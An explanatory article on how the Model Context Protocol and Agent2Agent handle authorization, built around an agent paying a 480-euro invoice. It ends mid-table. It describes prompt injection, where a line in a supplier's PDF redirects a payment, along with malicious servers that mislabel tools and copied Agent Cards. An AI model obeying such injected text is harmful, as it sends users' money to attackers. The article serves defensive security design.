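# Why interoperability standards for AI agents leave authorization unspecified

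## What an agent protocol does and what authorization means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. An agent may search a mailbox, edit a file or send money in response to an instruction in ordinary language. An agent protocol is a published set of message formats and rules that lets AI agents built by different parties work with tools or with one another. It specifies how an agent learns what a tool can do, sends a request and presents its credentials. The leading protocols mostly do not specify what those credentials permit, how long the permission lasts, or what happens when one agent passes it to another.

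The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at the AI company Anthropic, which released it in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, it was meant to replace the separate connector that each new data source required. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, while the project's maintainers kept control of its development, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

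Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand tasks to another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The first stable version came out in March 2026, and in August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. By then the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

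MCP and A2A differ in how much the calling agent can see. An MCP client calls a named tool with named inputs. An A2A client gets a description of the other agent, a task number and progress reports (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). It learns nothing about the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

### One invoice of 480 euros

Suppose a user asks an office assistant agent to pay one 480-euro invoice from a supplier. The assistant can access the user's mail, files and bank.

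The user types the request into an AI application, which passes it to a language model with descriptions of the available tools. The model first selects a mail search. The application's MCP client, the component that manages the connection to one MCP server, sends that call to the server connected to the mail system, which returns the invoice as text. The model may open the purchase order in the user's files to check the amount. Finally, it selects a payment tool and fills in 480 euros and the supplier's account number, and a second MCP client sends the call to a server that the bank runs.

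Even this small errand involves many parties. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists the user, the application, one or more clients and servers, the systems that issue permissions, and the databases and services behind the servers, often in different organizations. The chain grows if the assistant uses A2A to pass the payment to a bookkeeping agent at another company, or if someone other than the bank runs the payment server, because that server needs its own permission from the bank.

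The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal opinion post on the IETF's blog, describes a restaurant booking with much the same structure. The user's agent deals with a booking service's agent, which needs the user's credentials and perhaps a card payment that the user should confirm. The post's open questions include how to control permissions when handing credentials to agents.

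### Who is asking, for whom, and for what

When the payment call arrives, the bank has to establish who or what is making the request, which is called authentication. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (an identity standards body), divides authentication into confirming that the agent software is what it claims to be and confirming the identity of the human behind it.

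The bank also needs to know on whose behalf the assistant is acting. Delegation means giving another party authority to act on one's behalf. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which the assistant keeps its own identity and visibly represents the user, from impersonation, in which the bank cannot tell the assistant from the user. South reports that agents' actions today are often indistinguishable from their users'. If an assistant acting this way sent the supplier's 480 euros to the wrong account, the bank's log would show only that the account holder had sent the money, not that software had chosen the account number.

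Authorization is deciding whether that party may perform this action on this resource now. For the invoice, paying is a different action from reading a balance, the business account is a different resource from the user's savings, and "now" excludes a payment that went through yesterday. Even perfect authentication does not settle these questions. The bank can be certain that it is dealing with the office assistant, and that the assistant works for the account holder, without knowing whether the account holder wants to pay the 480 euros.

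Several parties have a say in that decision. The user consents, the user's employer may have a rule about who approves invoices, and the bank has its own limits. The language model selects the payment tool, but selecting an action doesn't give it permission to carry that action out. South therefore recommends that the surrounding infrastructure have its own decision point, where a service applies written policy, and an enforcement point, which intercepts each request and allows or blocks it. A rule that exists only in the assistant's instructions ("never pay more than 500 euros") has no enforcement point outside the assistant, so nothing else applies the rule if the model errs.

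Finally, authorization includes when a permission ends. Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. For the invoice, the permission would naturally end when the bank sends the money, but most permissions last for a set time or until someone cancels them. South points out that a long task can outlast the credential it started with, which is a reason to renew credentials, while a compromised agent has to lose its access immediately in every connected system.

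### Access tokens, scopes and the two servers

An earlier version of this problem arose when websites began to offer services that worked on a user's account at another site. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the old practice, in which the user gave the outside service the account password. The service then had more access than it needed, and the user could not limit how long that access lasted. The only way to cut off one service was to change the password, which cut off all of them.

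OAuth replaces the shared password with an access token, a credential that a program presents to a service to show that it has received access. The token usually carries one or more scopes. A scope is a text label that names what the token is for, and each service decides what its labels mean. An authorization server obtains consent and issues access tokens. A resource server holds the data or performs the action, and checks the token. For the invoice, the sequence might run as follows:

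1. The assistant's application sends the user's browser to the bank's authorization server and requests a scope, say `payments`.
2. The authorization server checks who the user is and asks whether the assistant may have this access.
3. The user agrees, and the authorization server issues the application an access token, perhaps valid for one hour. The user's password never reaches the assistant.
4. The application sends the payment instruction, with the token attached, to the bank's resource server.
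5. The resource server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scopes cover payments. It then makes the payment or refuses.

The one-hour limit in step 3 may restrict less than it appears to. Hardt's framework also allows the authorization server to issue a refresh token, which the application can use to get new access tokens after the old ones expire. An assistant with a refresh token may be able to make payments next week based on the consent the user gave today for one invoice.

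### What a valid token still permits

Every check in step 5 can succeed even if the payment is wrong. With a `payments` token, the assistant could send the supplier 4,800 euros, pay the same invoice twice, or transfer money to an account the user has never heard of. The bank's own limits or fraud checks might catch some of these payments, but the token doesn't help, because it carries the label `payments` and not the supplier or the amount of 480 euros. The user's instruction exists only in the conversation with the assistant.

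The gap is smaller with conventional software, because a person who fills in a payment form and clicks "send" has stated the amount and the payee in machine-readable form. An agent has to work them out. In South's example, a user uploads a scanned invoice and adds a spoken command, and the agent has to infer both what to do and how much authority the user meant to give. It can misread a figure. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. A line in the supplier's PDF giving new bank details might be enough to redirect the payment, and the transfer would still reach the bank with a valid token.

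The assistant needs one message, but a scope for reading mail may open the whole mailbox, and access to files raises the same difficulty. Least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, calls for narrower access. But the assistant might not know that it also needs the purchase order until it has read the invoice. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may be unpredictable at the time of deployment. They offer no answer. The obvious alternative is to ask the user at every step, but South expects this to fail at scale because people who face thousands of requests will approve them by reflex.

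For the payment itself, a narrower permission is possible today. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, start from the observation that an ordinary scope cannot express a request such as "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". Their extension to OAuth lets a program send a structured description in place of a label. Adapted to the invoice, it would look roughly like this:

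```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "480.00" },
  "creditorName": "Supplier",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the supplier's account number)" }
}
```

The authorization server can show the user these details before asking for consent, and the resource server can reject a payment that doesn't match them. A transfer of 4,800 euros would now fail, and so would a transfer to a stranger if the authorization request contained the right account number. If the assistant had already copied a fraudulent number from the PDF into that request, the user's review at the consent screen would be the remaining safeguard.

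### Three things a standard can fix

A standard for permissions can cover how a program requests and carries a permission, what the permission means, and which permissions a party should grant. People who argue about whether agent protocols "include authorization" are often talking about different items on this list.

Existing standards handle the requesting and carrying of authorization best. They specify the order of the messages, the names of the fields, where the token travels and which error comes back when a scope is insufficient. These rules let an assistant from one company ask for access at a bank that its developers have never dealt with. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification *Authorization* (2026) makes support for authorization optional, but South finds that the MCP community has settled on OAuth as its framework. Tabata, reviewing the July 2026 version of MCP, concludes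 that its changes clarify how established OAuth practice applies to agents and introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts.

The same scope name can mean different things on different services. At one bank, `payments` might cover transfers only to payees the user has already saved; at another, it might cover any transfer to any account. Both banks would be using OAuth correctly because, as the developer guide *The Resource Server* notes, OAuth defines no scopes itself and has no central registry of them. Structured requests like the one above have more precise fields, but each authorization server still controls how to interpret them. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of a service on which permission to write includes permission to read, though on another service it might not. They explain that there is therefore no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests and determine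 which would grant more access.

The lack of a way to compare permissions becomes a practical problem as soon as the assistant passes the invoice to the bookkeeping agent. A sensible rule for such a handover is attenuation, which means that delegated authority may shrink at each step but never grow. Checking this requires comparing the permission the bookkeeping agent receives with the one the assistant held. The bank can do this for its own permissions because it knows what its fields mean. The user's employer, or a third company in the chain, has no general way to do it.

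Which permissions to grant is a question of policy. A sole trader and a hospital could reasonably disagree about whether an office assistant should be able to act without human confirmation when paying 480 euros, paying 5,000 euros or making a first payment to a new supplier, and a bank might overrule both. A standard could still set minimum requirements, such as that every payment permission name an amount and a payee, without deciding the amount.

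The dispute over agent protocols is mainly about what permissions mean and which ones a party should grant. Tabata sees little need for a new model, arguing that organizations already manage access with OAuth and related standards and should apply the same practice consistently to agents. South agrees only when the agent stays within one domain of trust, such as a company's internal tools or a consumer's own services, and works while the user is present. In South's view, existing frameworks may fall short once agents act across such domains, run unattended or pass tasks to one another. If the assistant pays the invoice from the user's own account while the user watches and approves the amount, both of South's conditions hold and current tools should be adequate. If it pays invoices overnight through another company's agent, the bank receives a valid token but cannot tell how much of the user's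 authority came with it.

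## How MCP handles permission to use tools

Each of the four revisions of MCP since its launch has changed how a client obtains an access token, but none has defined what a token for a given tool permits. The specification leaves that decision to whoever runs the server, mostly for practical reasons that the maintainers have explained.

### From no authorization to OAuth

The version of MCP that Anthropic launched in November 2024 had no authorization rules. Authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), and each client and server could agree on their own method. This suited how people used MCP at the time. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the original design assumed a single AI application exchanging messages with a server program on the same computer. Early users downloaded and ran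 such servers, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*. A program that runs under the user's own account can usually open the user's files without a token.

A bank's server, by contrast, runs on the bank's computers, and strangers can send it requests. The revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorization framework for such remote servers, using OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. In the specification's main example, the MCP server was also the authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Clients could use Dynamic Client Registration to register automatically with servers they had not used before. The maintainers reasoned that no client can be configured in advance for every server and that manual registration would put users off.

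The revision of 18 June 2025 separated the jobs of the MCP server and the authorization server. It requires a protected MCP server to publish the address of its authorization server, and a client to name the MCP server for which it wants a token (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Previously, a client that found no published address tried defaults, such as `/authorize` and `/token` at the MCP server's own domain. The revision dropped those defaults, according to the identity company Descope (2025). This made it easier for a bank to use its existing authorization server.

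On 25 November 2025, the maintainers added a new way for clients to identify themselves, along with a procedure for choosing scopes and requesting more later. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) still described the June version as more widely implemented.

The current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. By then, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement lists six proposals that tighten authorization. Among other things, clients must now check which authorization server sent a reply and must not reuse one server's credentials at another. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog also schedules Dynamic Client Registration for removal.

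### The invoice, step by step

Suppose the bank runs a remote MCP server to which the office assistant has never connected. The bank has made up two scopes, `accounts:read` and `payments:write`. Under the July 2026 rules in the Model Context Protocol specification, paying the 480-euro invoice would go roughly like this:

1. The client calls a tool that reads the account balance, without a token. The server refuses with a 401 reply, the HTTP code for a request that lacks valid credentials. The reply contains the address of a metadata file and, if the bank follows the recommendation, the scope `accounts:read`.
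2. The client downloads this file, the protected resource metadata, which lists at least one authorization server. If it lists several, the client chooses.
3. The client downloads the authorization server's own metadata to find out where to send the user and where to collect tokens. It must stop here if the metadata show no support for PKCE, a technique that makes the one-time code in step 6 useless to anyone who intercepts it.
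4. The client identifies itself with a web address. At that address, its developer has published the application's name and the places to which the authorization server may send the user back. The authorization server downloads and checks this document.
5. The client opens the bank's consent page in the user's browser. Its request contains the scope and, in a field called `resource`, the address of the bank's MCP server. The user logs in and agrees.
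6. The authorization server sends the browser back with a one-time code and, in most cases, its own identifier. The client compares the identifier with the one it recorded earlier, then exchanges the code for an access token.
7. The client repeats its call with the token attached. The MCP server confirms that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server, and returns the balance.
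8. The client calls the payment tool with the supplier's account number and 480 euros. The token lacks `payments:write`, so the server refuses with a 403 reply, the code for insufficient permission. The client sends the user back to the consent page, this time requesting both scopes, and then retries the payment.

The refusal in step 8 might read:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
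    scope="payments:write",
    resource_metadata="https://mcp.bank.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
    error_description="Payment permission required for this operation"
```

The tool call includes the supplier and the amount, but this reply contains neither, and the token that follows need not include them.

Step 4 uses a Client ID Metadata Document, which the November 2025 revision introduced to replace automatic registration. In ordinary OAuth, a developer decides which services a program will connect to and registers it with each one in advance. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that an MCP user can paste in the address of any server, so the number of possible pairs of applications and servers has no limit. Under automatic registration, the same application on a Windows computer and a Mac produced two registrations, and an administrator could end up with thousands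 of records for one product. Anyone could also fill the database with junk, because the registration address accepted requests without credentials. A metadata document gives each application one identifier everywhere, and a bank can accept all applications that use one or only those from domains it trusts. The method is still unfinished, and Parecki and Smith (2026) published the July version as an IETF draft.

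It also leaves a gap in authentication, because the document proves who controls a web domain but not which program on the user's computer is waiting for the one-time code. A malicious program could give the genuine assistant's web address as its own and collect the code locally, while the consent page shows the user the genuine assistant's name. The countermeasures in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) mostly concern what the user sees. Authorization servers must display the address they will send the code to, and should add a warning if that address is on the user's machine.

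### Strict rules inside an optional part

MCP follows the usual vocabulary of internet standards, in which "must" is absolute, "should" allows exceptions for good reason, and "may" means optional. Its strictest authorization rules are about where a token is valid. MCP servers must publish protected resource metadata. Clients must send the `resource` field with every token request, even if the authorization server ignores it. MCP servers must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for them, so a token the user granted for a calendar server should not work on a bank's server, even if someone steals it.

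An MCP server must not forward the client's token to another service. According to the Model Context Protocol security guide, forwarding can bypass limits and monitoring, makes the logs record the wrong party, and can turn the server into a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

Suppose a payments company, rather than the bank, runs the MCP server. To pay the invoice, the company needs a second token from the bank's authorization server. MCP keeps the two tokens separate but has no rule relating what they permit. The user may have given the assistant a scope for small payments while the company holds a token for payments of any size. In that case, only the company's own software can stop the assistant from making a transfer of 48,000 euros. Attenuation would require comparing the two permissions, which MCP provides no way to do.

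These rules apply only to products that support authorization, which is optional. Products that communicate over HTTP "should" follow the specification. The November 2025 revision also let clients and servers negotiate their own authorization scheme (Model Context Protocol overview, 2025). A public weather server has little reason to require a token, but a bank server that accepted payments without one could still exchange valid MCP messages.

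Local servers are a larger exception. They usually exchange messages with the application over STDIO, every program's standard input and output channels. The specification says they should not use the OAuth procedure and should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings and secrets that the computer supplies when a program starts. If the assistant reached the bank through a local server with a bank key in its settings, there would be no 401 reply, no consent page and no MCP scope. The key would permit whatever the bank had authorized it to do, perhaps for years. The security guide warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client, and it recommends running them in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach.

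MCP does not cover the authorization server's inner workings, even for remote servers. The bank decides how to check the user's identity, what to show on the consent page and how long a token lasts. The security rules recommend short-lived tokens but don't specify a lifetime.

Each server also defines its own scope names and meanings, as in OAuth generally. MCP's list of underlying standards does not include Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that could have put the supplier and the 480 euros into the permission itself. With enough effort, a bank could get a similar result using scopes, because the MCP specification lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments and does not require it to list them all in advance. The bank could answer the payment call with a scope created for that one payment and show the amount on its consent page. The client would pass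 the scope along without interpreting it.

### Scopes that only accumulate

A client connecting to the bank's server for the first time has to determine which scopes to request. If the 401 reply names scopes, the client should request those. If it names none, the client should request every scope listed as supported in the server's metadata. If there is no such list, the client omits the scope parameter from its request.

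The November specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) explains the middle rule. Clients are general-purpose programs that "typically lack domain-specific knowledge" about scopes, so the request lets the authorization server and the user decide at the consent stage. The maintainers consider this consistent with least privilege because they intend the list to contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic functions.

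How much access the client requests therefore depends on the list. If the bank lists only `accounts:read`, the fallback does no harm. If the bank lists everything it supports, an assistant that only needs to read a balance will also request permission to send money. The security guide describes this failure, in which an attacker steals a broad token because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all. The guide defends the fallback but later lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. Both pieces of advice work if server operators keep their lists short, but a client can't tell whether a list has been kept short or includes every scope the server supports. The client also uses the fallback only when an operator has ignored the recommendation to name scopes in the 401 reply, and such an operator probably can't be trusted to keep the list minimal.

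The consent page is then the remaining safeguard. An authorization server may grant fewer scopes than the client requested, but someone has to notice that the request was too broad. According to the guide, some users will abandon a page with a long list of scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation, like South, worries that users will approve the list by reflex.

Requesting scopes one at a time, as in step 8, avoids much of this but proved hard to implement. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Ahmet Soormally, an engineer at the software company WunderGraph, describes testing it with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit. The server had one scope for reading employee records and another for changing them. The client connected with the reading scope, then tried to change a record. The server's 403 reply named only the writing scope, and the client obtained a new token with that scope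 but without the reading one. The next read failed, the client swapped back to the reading scope, and the browser opened consent pages in an endless loop.

The documentation had given developers conflicting guidance. The November specification called for servers to repeat the scopes that a client already held, while the security guide called for them to name only the scopes the operation needed. Soormally argued that the client should combine the scopes, because the server can identify what each operation requires and the client has a record of what it has collected. The July 2026 revision adopted this division of work, so the client now requests all the scopes it has previously requested plus any new ones in the latest 403 reply.

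This ends the loop, but *R* never shrinks. After paying the invoice, the assistant holds a token with `payments:write`. It might next check whether a refund has arrived, using a token that can also send money. There is no matching step-down procedure for giving a scope back. A client could discard the token and start again with a smaller request, but no rule requires it to. And because *R* includes everything the client requested, not only what the user granted, a scope that the user once refused can reappear in the next request, although the guide advises clients to remember recent refusals.

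Step-up requests are still a clear improvement on requesting every scope at the start, since an assistant that never pays a bill never gets the payment scope. But a client can still hold every scope it has ever needed. Under least privilege, it would hold only the scopes its current task needs, which could be far fewer for a long-lived assistant.

In *MCP* (2026), the identity company WorkOS raises another problem, which is that a user's login may be too old for the action an agent is taking. Its example is an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The server has a standard reply for a missing scope, but none for a login that is too old. An OAuth extension, RFC 9470, supplies such a reply, but MCP does not include it. WorkOS calls this a defensible choice, since MCP's designers have avoided turning it into an authentication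 protocol, but argues that the gap matters more as agents work unattended for hours or days.

WorkOS sells a product for the workaround, but the workaround doesn't require it. An MCP server can pause a call and send the user to a web page. The bank could use that page to show the supplier and the 480 euros, require a fresh login, and accept the approval only for a call with exactly those details. This would come close to a permission for one payment, but every bank would have to design its own version.

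### Why a client can't rely on a tool's description

The checks so far take place at the server. The client has its own decision to make, which is whether to consult the user before it calls a tool. Tool annotations, which arrived with the March 2025 revision, are meant to help with that. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool's description:

| Hint | What it indicates | Value if absent |
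|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to adding to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

A client might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. The default values are cautious, but they apply only if the client honors them, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that clients vary in how strictly they do.

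These hints don't fit the invoice payment well. A payment adds a transaction and deletes nothing, so a developer at the bank could honestly set `destructiveHint` to "no". A client that warned only about destructive tools would then send the 480 euros without warning the user. `idempotentHint` is more useful, because "no" means that an automatic retry might pay the supplier twice.

A bigger problem is that each server describes its own tools. A malicious server can label a tool read-only, then delete the user's files when the client calls it. While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, require clients to distrust it unless they trust the server,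 and let each client decide how much weight to give it. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

Even accurate hints can mislead when a session combines several tools. The mail search that finds the invoice is read-only, but it also brings in the supplier's PDF, which may contain injected instructions. The agent can then use the payment tool to carry them out. Neither tool's annotation shows the risk of using the two together. In March 2026, the maintainers were considering five proposals for further annotations or related features, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

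Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers judge new annotations by whether they remain useful when some servers get them wrong. If a proposal depends on the annotation being true, they consider it a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the tools. That is sensible advice, but MCP's authorization layer contains no contract about what a tool does. To determine whether a tool can move money, a client has only an untrusted hint from the annotation and an undefined label from the scope.

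### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Companies' more immediate complaint was the number of consent pages. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) called repeated prompts one of the biggest pain points for companies that use MCP. Under the standard procedure, each employee connects each server separately, the security team has no common policy to enforce, and an employee can mistakenly connect a personal account to a work tool. The June post announced a stable version of an optional extension that removes the repeated prompts.

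The extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system through which employees log in to their work applications. An administrator defines once which employees may use which MCP servers, based on their groups, roles and conditions of access. When an employee logs in, the identity provider gives the client a signed statement, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. The client exchanges this statement for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server. The employee never sees a consent page for that server, and the company gets one record of access decisions. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, Anthropic and Visual Studio Code added it to their clients, and the first servers included those of Asana, Figma and Linear. The extension is useful only if the identity provider,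 the client and the server's authorization server interoperate.

In the invoice example, the employer could open the bank's MCP server only to the finance department. When someone leaves the department, the administrator can change that person's access in one place. This is the control that Parecki (2025) set out to give employers in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*.

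The extension does not contain the policy, so the employer still has to decide who should have access to the bank and whether a 480-euro invoice needs a second signature. The bank still defines `payments:write`. Atlassian, for example, still issues its own scoped tokens after checking the employer's statement.

Removing the consent page spares employees a prompt they might have approved by reflex, but it also removes a chance for them to see what the assistant is about to receive. The administrator's policy has to limit that access instead, and policies that follow existing groups and roles were mostly written for people. An accountant's role may cover every supplier the company pays. An assistant that gets its access from that role could start with the same access, even when its only task is to handle one invoice.

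## How A2A handles permission between agents

In A2A, an agent that lacks the authority for a step can pause and ask for it, and the request can pass back through several agents until it reaches a person. The protocol doesn't define what that person's approval permits, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it.

### The Agent Card, the message and the task

Suppose the office assistant now hands the 480-euro invoice to a bookkeeping agent at an accounting firm instead of paying it itself. The bookkeeping agent checks the invoice and asks a payment agent at a third company to send the money.

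The assistant first downloads the bookkeeping agent's Agent Card, a JSON file that describes the agent. Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to include a name, a description, network addresses and a list of skills, such as "pay supplier invoices". Optional fields list the authentication methods the agent accepts and the OAuth scopes each skill needs.

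The firm can sign its card but doesn't have to. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send work. An assistant that accepted the copy would send the invoice to a stranger. Checking the signature against the firm's known key would expose the change, but Ghumare points out that it would not show whether the firm deserves the job.

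The assistant then sends a message, which might look like this:

```
{
  "messageId": "msg-1",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Please settle the attached invoice." },
    { "url": "https://files.example/invoice.pdf",
      "mediaType": "application/pdf" }
  ]
}
```

A2A marks any message from a client to a server as `ROLE_USER`, so the bookkeeping agent can't tell from this field whether a person or another agent wrote the instruction.

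The bookkeeping agent can reply directly or create a task, which is a record with an ID, a status, a history and eventually some outputs. The assistant uses the ID to check progress, add information or request cancellation. The assistant sends its credential separately from the message, usually in an HTTP header. Unlike MCP, A2A has the client obtain that credential "out-of-band", through a process outside the protocol.

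### How an approval request reaches a person

A task paused for permission has the status `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, version 0.2.1 (May 2025), already included an `auth-required` state for agents that needed a credential for another system. The client would fetch the credential and provide it in a later message. Version 1.0 adds human approval before a destructive action and has credentials sent directly to the agent that needs them, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The terminology is still muddled, because the list of states defines this one as "authentication is required", while the section on using it is about authorization.

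For the invoice, the chain might work like this:

1. The assistant sends its message, and the bookkeeping agent creates task 1.
2. The bookkeeping agent checks the invoice and sends its own message to the payment agent, which creates task 2.
3. The payment agent has no authority over the user's bank account. It sets task 2 to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains that paying 480 euros to the supplier requires the account holder's approval.
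4. The bookkeeping agent can't approve a payment from someone else's account. It sets task 1 to the same status and writes its own explanation.
5. The assistant shows the request to the user.
6. The user logs in at the bank and approves. The bank sends a credential straight to the payment agent, so the assistant and the bookkeeping agent never see it.
7. The payment agent sends the money and completes task 2. It may resume without announcing that the credential has arrived, so the bookkeeping agent has to follow task 2 through a live stream, notifications or repeated checks. It then completes task 1.

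A2A doesn't guarantee that a person decides whether to grant an authorization request. A client may satisfy the request itself or turn to another agent or service. For example, an accounting firm could hold a credential for a user's account and let its agent approve every payment under 500 euros. That might be sensible, but the agent making the payment may have no way to tell the accounting agent's approval from the user's own.

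Each agent writes its own explanation in free text, so at step 4, "480 euros to this account number" could become "the usual supplier payment". The user can still check the amount and the payee if the bank's page shows them, but if the assistant collects the approval in its own chat window, the user depends on a description that several language models may have rewritten.

### Mandatory checks with no prescribed content

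Section 13.1 of the A2A specification requires a server to check authorization on every request, including any attempt to read, list, cancel or follow a task. The check must come before any database query that could reveal whether the task exists. So if another customer of the accounting firm guesses the ID of task 1, the server must not send them the invoice. Ghumare advises giving the same reply for a forbidden task as for a nonexistent one, because a different reply would let outsiders discover valid IDs.

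Software support for these checks has lagged. According to *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026), a post by the open-source Java server project WildFly, A2A's Java kit gained an interface for per-user task authorization in version 1.1.0. That version came out in June, about three months after the specification. MCP is looser on this point. Mindgard, an AI security company, reports that a proposal for long-running MCP tasks required a permission check on each task request, but that the sentence requiring it is missing from the specification of 28 July 2026.

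Whoever implements an A2A server decides what it checks before authorizing a request. Section 7.5 calls authorization logic "implementation-specific" and suggests that servers consider the skills requested, the actions attempted, data policies and any OAuth scopes. Section 13.1 leaves authorization boundaries to each agent's authorization model. The accounting firm might decide by user, by job role or by client company, and the specification only recommends that the firm document its choice.

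A2A's working draft is more explicit about approvals than the published 1.0 text. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, quotes the draft's new section 7.6.4. Under this section, the protocol "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of what the agent obtains. An agent must not treat a pause for approval as permission, or assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages on the same task. Ghumare presents both prohibitions as current rules, but they come from the draft.

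The draft does require the credential's issuer, an A2A extension or the agent's own implementation to define what an approval means. The last option weakens the rule considerably, because the payment agent's developer could decide that one approval covers every payment in task 2 for the next 30 days, and the agent would still conform. If the bank defines the approval instead, the limit comes from outside the agent.

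Cancelling a task is not a substitute for revoking permission. If the user changes their mind after step 6, the assistant can ask the bookkeeping agent to cancel task 1. The specification only requires the bookkeeping agent to try, and it has no rule that cancelling task 1 also cancels task 2 or revokes the credential the bank has issued.

Developers have started to fill the gap in incompatible ways. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, puts its request for a missing credential in a field called `authChallenge` and accepts the access token inside a message. The documentation for a Rust library, *a2a-rust 0.1.0* on docs.rs, defines a different record with a login address, an authentication scheme and a list of scopes. An assistant written for one would need extra code to handle the other. MuleSoft's method can also expose the token to every agent that relays the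 message. The specification allows this by agreement, but recommends that only the agent that asked for the credential can use it. More than 150 organizations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), so many more private formats could appear.

### A request that names no operation

A policy engine is software that compares requests with written rules. It can check an MCP call against a rule such as "allow `pay_invoice` up to 500 euros" because the call contains a tool name and an amount. The assistant's A2A message instead contains a sentence and a PDF. As AGNTCY points out, neither the message nor the task has a field that names the skill or operation, so the receiving agent infers it from the content.

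At the accounting firm, a policy engine could check who sent the message and which scopes the sender holds, but it could not reliably determine whether "settle the attached invoice" means recording a debt, matching it to an earlier payment or sending money. The firm could have a second language model classify each message first, but injected text in the PDF might mislead that model too.

The Agent Card can list the scopes that a "pay supplier invoices" skill needs, but the request doesn't include the skill's ID. This mismatch dates back to at least May 2025, when Google's version of the specification suggested authorizing requests by skill ID even though messages had no field for one. The scopes in use can also be very broad. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, to follow a task on Google's own A2A service, a client needs either the `cloud-platform` or the `ces` scope, and neither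 names a task or a skill.

AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the operation in the message's metadata. Adapted to the invoice, the declaration could be:

```
"metadata": {
  "https://example.org/a2a/declared-operation/v1": {
    "skillId": "pay-invoice",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "resources": ["invoice:2291"]
  }
}
```

The firm's policy engine could now reject the request before the bookkeeping agent does any work. Because the assistant writes the declaration, the declaration must only be able to narrow the assistant's existing authority. Otherwise, an assistant could gain authority by declaring it. The bookkeeping agent would also have to compare the declaration with the work it performs, which again means interpreting the message. The extension is only a proposal, and the address in the example is a placeholder.

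### Keeping delegated authority from growing

Set notation gives the attenuation rule a compact form. Let A0 be the set of actions that the user has authorized the assistant to take. A1 is the set that the assistant passes to the bookkeeping agent, and A2 is the set that the bookkeeping agent passes to the payment agent. The rule is:

**A2 ⊆ A1 ⊆ A0**

Everything the payment agent may do must be something the bookkeeping agent may do, and everything the bookkeeping agent may do must be something the assistant may do. For the invoice, the sets could be:

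| Set | Holder | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Office assistant | Read the business account; pay any saved supplier up to 5,000 euros, until Friday |
| A1 | Bookkeeping agent | Pay this supplier up to 480 euros, until midnight |
| A2 | Payment agent | Pay this supplier exactly 480 euros, within ten minutes |

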